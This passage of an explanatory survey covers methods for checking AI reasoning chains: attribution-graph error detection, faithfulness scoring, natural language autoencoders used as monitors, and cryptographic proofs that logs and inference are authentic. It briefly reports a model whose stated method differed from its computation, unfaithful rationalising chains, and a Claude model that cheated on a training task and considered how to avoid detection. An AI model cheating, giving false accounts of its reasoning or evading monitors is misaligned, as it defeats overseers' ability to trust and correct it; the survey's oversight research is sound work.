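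4. **Classify the step.** A standard classifier, made of many small decision trees, learns from labelled examples which measurements go with faulty steps.

Llama wrote all the chains, because the method needs the model's internal state as well as the text. The tasks were Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic problems with up to ten operations, and GSM8K word problems. For the first two tasks, the researchers kept a step only if a program and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed on its label. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's labels and reviewed some of them by hand.

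People also labelled about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps. They agreed with the larger model on 84% of them and with each other on 87%. Most disagreements were about steps that followed a mistake, so the researchers cut off every chain after its first wrong step.

#### What the scores mean

The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step looks more suspicious to the classifier than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 50%. The last two columns give the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones:

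| Task | Steps that are faulty | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged, CRV | Correct steps flagged, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% | 86.3% |

CRV was the best method on every task, but it would be almost useless as a filter on GSM8K. Out of 1,000 steps, 66 are faulty. CRV flags 63 of these, but also about 744 of the 934 correct steps, so only 8% of its flags are right, compared with 6.6% for flagging steps at random.

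A stricter threshold misses more errors but makes each flag more likely to be right. Averaged over all thresholds, about 29% of CRV's flags on arithmetic were right, compared with 1.2% for random flags. On GSM8K, the average was 14%.

The table compares CRV with methods that use the model's output probabilities or simple measurements of its activations, but not with a verifier that reads the step. The results therefore show that the graph contains information that internal measurements requiring less compute do not capture. They do not show that CRV would find more errors than a language model reading a step such as "3 × 12 = 38".

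#### What the classifier detects

The layout of the graph's arrows mattered least, although Zhao and colleagues had expected errors to leave a "structural fingerprint" on the graph. Removing the measurements of layout raised the share of correct arithmetic steps wrongly flagged from 37% to 39%, while removing the measurements of feature strength and influence raised it to 49%.

The researchers built the graph at the last token of a step, where the model is predicting what comes after the step, so the graph captures the calculation that produced "36" only indirectly. When they instead built it at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the current one, AUROC fell to 86% on arithmetic but stayed at 70% on GSM8K. CRV could therefore predict errors on the GSM8K word problems equally well without the step, so it may partly be detecting that the model has reached a difficult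 point. Problem length doesn't explain the arithmetic results, since CRV kept its lead when the researchers compared only problems with the same number of operations.

#### From one task to another

A general sign of bad reasoning should carry over to new tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on each task and tested it on the others, with these AUROC scores:

| Training task | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
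|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Two of the scores are below 50%. A classifier trained on Boolean expressions tends to rate correct GSM8K steps as more likely to be wrong than faulty ones, so using it is worse than having no classifier. Training on all three tasks works fairly well, but checking legal reasoning would first require a large set of labelled legal steps.

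*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also found patterns in answers based on retrieved documents. It compared the attribution graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of several collections. The correct answers had deeper graphs and drew on the evidence more evenly.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

Evidence from a model's internal computation can help predict that a step is wrong, or show which computation produced it. This evidence bears only indirectly on whether the step is correct, because whether 36 follows from 3 × 12 doesn't depend on how the model calculated it. But it is needed to identify the computation behind a step, since the text alone isn't enough for that.

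*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example of the second use, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features computed the sum's approximate size, and others computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation is a valid argument for 95, but the graph is evidence that the model didn't add the numbers that way.

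A graph can also suggest that a written chain of reasoning had little effect. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem. Most of the influence on the chosen token came from internal biases, above all from the marker that begins every text, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt.

CRV mainly supports the first use. Its classifier's inputs are summary figures, such as the average strength of the features, and don't include what any feature means. The evidence for the second use comes from two interventions.

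In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It wrote 5 + 9 = 14 and then 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the second step, and the researchers used its measurements to find a strongly active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. They set this feature to zero and reran the model from that point. It now wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. In the other case, −(5 + (4 × 9)), Llama treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, Llama wrote −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

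The interventions are good evidence that these features affected what Llama wrote, but weaker evidence of why the steps were wrong. Llama presumably needs a multiplication feature for correct products too, so finding that one contributed to "7 × 14" mostly confirms that the step was a multiplication. The mistake was to multiply before adding, and its cause lies further back in the graph. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and don't report how often such repairs succeed.

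### Looking for unfaithful chains

Shen and colleagues use attribution graphs to test causal faithfulness. Their method, CIE-Scorer, saves computation by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. Priority goes to tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions. CIE-Scorer then builds two graphs whose nodes are the chain's sentences. One represents each sentence by its traced features, and the other by the model's average activation over the sentence. If the two graphs are far apart, the method classifies the chain as unfaithful.

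The researchers also adapted CRV to this task, but it couldn't handle two of the four question sets because tracing every token took too much memory. On the other two, CIE-Scorer classified 78% and 77% of the chains correctly, compared with 68% and 63% for CRV, and used about half as much memory.

These figures depend on labels from people who read the chains and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seems to rationalise an answer already chosen. The annotators couldn't observe the computation, so their labels are informed guesses about it. CIE-Scorer also learns its distance measure from such labels. Training pulls the two graphs together for chains labelled faithful and pushes them apart for the rest. A large distance therefore means that a chain resembles those labelled unfaithful, which isn't independent evidence that the text and the computation disagree.

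### What separates the graph from the model

The original Llama generated the chains in the CRV experiments, but the graphs describe a modified version in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Where a transcoder imitates its MLP poorly, the graph may show an influence that the original model didn't have, or miss one that it did. Zhao and colleagues add that their features are only one possible way to divide up the model's activity, and that the graph's arrows approximate the real flow of information.

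In November 2026, two groups proposed working without the substitute. They argue that researchers gave up too early on neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron look confusing as a list, but its effect on the output is simple. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. A graph of neurons would describe the model itself, although a person would still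 have to interpret it.

The amount of computing CRV needs is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs, and CRV then has to build a graph for every step. They estimate it needs orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary verification, and they present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the same signs of error appear in much larger ones.

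The CRV study also avoided reasoning models because their searching and backtracking would have obscured the computation behind a single step. Cutting each chain at its first error also removed any later recovery. CRV has therefore not been tested on the long, self-correcting chains that ReasoningFlow was designed for.

### Translating internal activity into text

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

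Lindsey also points out that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a reader to check.

One of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, on the theory that a description has to contain much of the information in an activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it. The score is

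1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers' NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the reconstructions.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that this reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. An NLA may still name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

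The researchers also tested whether a description reflects something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings for the second line. The method worked only about half the time.

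So far, NLAs have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data that wrongly paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and an NLA indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

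A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists individual words that an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Because it doesn't write sentences, it has less scope to add false details, though the researchers still have to filter out spurious words. Like MicroLens, it could help researchers look for an answer before the model has written any reasoning steps.

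Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if some of its descriptions are false, because investigators can follow up its warnings by other means. Evidence about a single step has to be more reliable. If an NLA describes an activation as representing 14 pencils per box, the model may have misread the question or the NLA may have made up the number. Finding out which would take a separate test, such as changing the activation and rerunning the model.

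## Proving that the record is authentic

Every check so far depends on the text being what the model wrote. An auditor can't assume this when the log comes from the company being audited. Cryptographic certificates can help, because they let a third party confirm a claim without trusting whoever made it.

Suppose a model answers the pencil question with the lines "3 × 12 = 38", "36 − 10 = 26" and "The answer is 26". The answer is right, but the first line is wrong. The operator could still obtain genuine certificates for three different claims about this chain:

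| Claim | Why it can hold for the faulty chain |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered this text | These are the original lines, mistake included |
| This model produced the text from this input | Models do sometimes write false sums |
| The output satisfies a stated rule | The rule may be only that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 36 |

The third certificate would show that the reasoning is valid only if the rule required every line to follow from its premises. Someone would then have to translate both the rule and the lines into a formal language.

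### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts that have the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current step and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, stepᵢ)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds all the numbers in the new line and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the operator starts from 0, publishes the last fingerprint, and later changes 38 to 36 to hide the model's mistake:

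| Original log | Fingerprint | Edited log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 38 | 053 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 051 |
| 36 − 10 = 26 | 443 | 36 − 10 = 26 | 429 |
| The answer is 26 | 127 | The answer is 26 | 029 |

The edit changes the fingerprint of its own line and of both later lines. Anyone who knows the published 127 can recompute the chain from the edited log, get 029 and conclude that something has changed. (With the toy function, the operator could easily find another edit that gives 127.)

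The operator has to give the last fingerprint to someone else before the edit, or they could replace it. The chain also covers only what the operator put into it, so a log can pass every check and still be incomplete.

A published fingerprint can serve as a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Lecture notes from MIT give two requirements: nobody can work out the contents from the commitment (hiding), and the sender can't later reveal different contents (binding). A plain hash of a short text isn't hiding, because anyone can hash likely texts, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matches. The sender therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing and later reveals both.

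A Merkle tree lets the sender reveal one step without revealing the others. The sender combines the fingerprints of the steps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint remains. If there are 1,024 steps, the sender can prove that one of them belongs to the tree by revealing that step and ten fingerprints.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Hashes can't show who or what wrote a text, since a person could have typed all three lines. A provider might also run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The hosting company Chutes documents that its fast version of Google's Gemma 4 31B uses less precise numbers than the original. A dishonest host could make the same change without telling anyone.

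A zero-knowledge proof of inference rules this out without revealing the model's weights. The provider commits to the weights, rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, and proves that the equations hold for the given input and output (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a client confirm a sum without adding up its terms. For example, suppose the provider claims that the values of g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy add up to 10 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

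1. The provider adds up the values over y only and sends the result, 8x + 1. The client checks that this gives 1 + 9 = 10 over x = 0 and x = 1, then picks a random x, say 5. The provider now has to defend the value 41.
2. The provider sends g(5, y) = 15 + 11y. The client checks that 15 + 26 = 41, picks a random y, say 4, and gets 59.
3. The client calculates g(5, 4) directly and also gets 59.

A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 9x + 1. This formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0, so a random x almost always leaves the provider with another false value to defend. The last step then exposes the false claim. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the client gets the values for the last step from the provider's commitments.

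#### What the proofs cost

Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because it has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using numbers of up to about 256 bits where AI chips normally use 8 or 16. According to Xia and colleagues, the zkLLM system needs over 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A model normally makes a new pass for every token it writes.

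*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the whole output at once instead of repeating the proof for each token. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and a client can verify the result in 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens per minute, proving a chain of 4,200 tokens, the average length in the Thought Anchors experiments, would take about 49 minutes. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

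The company Attestable reports a far higher speed of 53 tokens per second for the much larger Gemma 4 31B on a single high-end GPU. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable had not disclosed which proof system it used as of 12 August 2026. Without that information, nobody outside the company can assess whether a false proof could pass.

Even a sound proof has gaps that matter for a chain of thought. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so a proof applies to that version of the model. A provider could also run the model fifty times and certify only the chain it liked best, unless the proof fixes in advance the random numbers used to pick tokens. The proof also doesn't show that the answer depended on the chain.

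### Checking one random path

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save most of this work by checking only a small part of the calculation. The provider commits to the model's weights once. For each answer, it also commits to the activation of every neuron. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. For each neuron j on this path, the provider reveals the relevant weights and activations, and the client checks that

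aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ).

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, the aᵢ are the activations of the neurons that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the connection weights, and φ is a fixed function. Suppose φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and a neuron receives activations of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 1. Its activation should be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If the provider committed to 5, the check fails.

The researchers compared their method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B:

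| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Client's time | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee. It covers the case where a provider runs a different model and submits that model's real activations. In tests on 25 sequences, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably on every path examined, although their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. This is good evidence that the attacks they tried don't work, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

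They leave open how to stop a provider that can invent any output and any activations. If such a provider needs to falsify only one neuron in a layer of N, a random path has a 1/N chance of passing through it. Llama-2-7B's layers are at least 4,096 neurons wide, so it could take about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of catching the provider.

The researchers argue that a low chance of detection is often enough, because a provider that cheats routinely will eventually get caught and may face penalties. This is reasonable for policing a service that answers millions of questions, but much less helpful to an auditor investigating one medical recommendation. The method also reveals some weights and activations, which a company may want to keep secret.

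Another approach is to have two providers run the same model. If their results differ, a referee can repeatedly halve the calculation to find the first operation on which they disagree, and redo only that one. For a billion operations, this takes about 30 halvings. The method works only if at least one provider is honest and both do the arithmetic in exactly the same way.

### Certifying that an output satisfies a rule

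A client may not care which model produced an output, as long as the output obeys certain rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to turn a logical rule into a polynomial that equals 0 when the rule holds and is positive when it doesn't. An equation t = u becomes (t − u)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is.

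For the pencils, the rule "the total is 36, and the number left is the total minus 10" becomes

(total − 36)² + (left − total + 10)².

The polynomial is 0 when the rule holds. A total of 36 with 26 left gives 0, but a total of 38 with 28 left gives 4, so the rule fails. The provider can then use a cryptographic proof to show that the polynomial is 0, keeping the underlying data private if necessary. Gabbay notes that this proof doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

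#### Proof-carrying output

Avni and colleagues combine a rule with a record of who relied on it and when. In their scheme, an authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ that a program can always decide. An output y complies for an input x if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system attaches a formal proof of compliance to its output, and an independent program checks the proof. This extends proof-carrying code from programs to answers.

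Before anyone acts on the output, the person or organisation relying on it commits to the following items together:

- the query and the rule
- the output and its proof
- the version of the program that checked the proof
- a trusted timestamp

The commitment goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes, so a company can't later deny what it relied on or substitute a better proof that it found after something went wrong. The proof itself stays private until an audit. Recording the checker's version also lets an auditor identify the affected decisions and check their proofs again if the checker turns out to have a bug, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026.

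Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating taxes, checking whether an autonomous vehicle obeyed its rules, and showing how a system reached a recommendation. Their work does not cover free prose, or check whether the inputs are authentic or the rule is correct. In the benefit example from VeriCoT, a forged birth certificate or a published rule with the wrong age limit could therefore lead to a valid certificate that Charlie qualifies.

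Excluding free prose rules out most chains of thought. The formal proof is a separate text, as with the Lean proofs of OpenAI's results, so the ledger would contain nothing about the chain of thought that led to the answer.

### TRUST

Someone has to judge the steps that no formal rule covers. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes distributing this work among many auditors, so that nobody has to trust a single one. Language models divide a chain of reasoning into a graph with five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. Programs check the calculations, language models check most of the reasoning, and people check the hardest parts.

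Each auditor sees only some segments, which makes it harder to copy the model's reasoning. Auditors commit to their votes by submitting hashes and reveal the votes only after everyone has committed, so they can't copy each other. A public ledger stores the commitments and results, while the reasoning chain is stored elsewhere. The ledger proves which votes the auditors cast, but the verdict can still be wrong if they judge badly.

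Hiding most of the chain also makes the auditors' work harder. An auditor who sees only "36 − 10 = 26" can confirm the subtraction but can't tell whether 36 was the right total. A longer version of the paper, Huang, Tan and colleagues' *TRUST* (2026), also gives auditors the segments directly above theirs in the graph, which would expose the mistake in this case.

#### The 30% guarantee

Huang and colleagues state that TRUST guarantees correct results with up to 30% malicious auditors. Their experiments simulated up to 20% by reversing that share of the votes. At 20%, TRUST's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.4%, while the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote among language models fell from 68.7% to 61.4%.

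Their own assumptions about human auditors make the guarantee hard to accept for segments that people check. Suppose 10% of the people are malicious and the honest ones make mistakes 30% of the time. Each vote is then right with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A correct segment needs four votes out of five to pass, which happens with a probability of

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

The 2026 version gives 0.847 for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula. With 30% malicious auditors, the probability falls to about 0.18. A larger panel wouldn't help, because the system requires about two thirds of the votes and fewer than two thirds are right on average. In this design, people check only about a tenth of the cases, so the guarantee depends on the programs and language models being right much more often.

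#### Do the auditors err independently?

The calculation for language models assumes that each one errs 5% of the time, independently of the others. A faulty segment passes only if at least four of the five models approve it, so about 3 in 100,000 faulty segments would pass. If all five models missed the same 5% of faults, 5,000 in 100,000 would pass. The 2026 version acknowledges that errors may be correlated and recommends using models from different families.

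The 2025 experiment suggests that the models' errors are strongly correlated. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right about 75% of the time, given each model's accuracy. It was right 68.7% of the time, only one percentage point more than the best single model. Verifiers in the LeanPRM tests also shared errors. Secret voting stops auditors from copying each other but does not prevent mistakes they make for the same reason.

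TRUST's payments could make this worse, because the system pays auditors who agree with the panel and may fine those who don't. An expert who alone notices a subtle error could lose money for reporting it. Huang and colleagues suggest planting segments with known errors to catch auditors who approve everything. This would help with the kinds of error that someone has thought to plant.

The term "proof of reasoning" also appears in HackQuest's *Proof-of-Reasoning (POR)*, a hackathon project. Participants submit proofs divided into steps, validators score them, and the median score decides the outcome. The project is still a design, so it illustrates one use of the term but is not evidence that the method works.

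### When the provider withholds the chain

All of these methods require access to the full chain, and with commercial models often only the provider has it. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave users a summary of the reasoning in August 2025 but hid the full text. OpenAI charged for the hidden tokens as output, according to its documentation at the time, and one request in the paper used 2,624 of them. With open models, users can get the full text. For example, Gemma 4 31B writes out its reasoning before the answer when a user turns this feature on, according to Chutes's documentation.

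Providers hide the reasoning partly to stop competitors from training models on it. They could still publish a cryptographic commitment to the hidden reasoning with every answer. In a later dispute, an auditor or a court could ask for the reasoning and confirm that nobody had changed it since. A provider could also send the user an encrypted copy to keep until someone with the key needs to read it. Neither method shows that the text is the reasoning the model actually produced.

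*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether the provider charges for more reasoning than the model wrote. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes the simplest version of this fraud, in which the provider reports too many tokens. In CoIn, the provider converts each hidden token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts these lists into a Merkle tree. A trusted auditor opens a random sample to check the count. Small trained networks then test whether the sampled tokens fit the text around them and whether that text is relevant to the answer, in case the provider has added filler.

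CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were forged. Neither test checks whether the reasoning is correct, so "3 × 12 = 38" would pass both because it is relevant to a question about 3 boxes of 12 pencils.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a certain model wrote a chain of reasoning and then the visible answer, without revealing the chain. If the chain were in a formal language, the proof could also show that a proof checker had accepted every step, so the user would know that the argument was valid without reading it. The proof couldn't do this for a chain in ordinary language, because there is no exact rule for checking the steps.

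The same difficulty applies to summaries. A provider could prove that a certain program produced the summary from the hidden chain, but not that the summary includes everything that matters. For example, "I multiplied the boxes by the pencils and subtracted 10" fairly summarizes the three lines at the start of this section but omits the only mistake in them.
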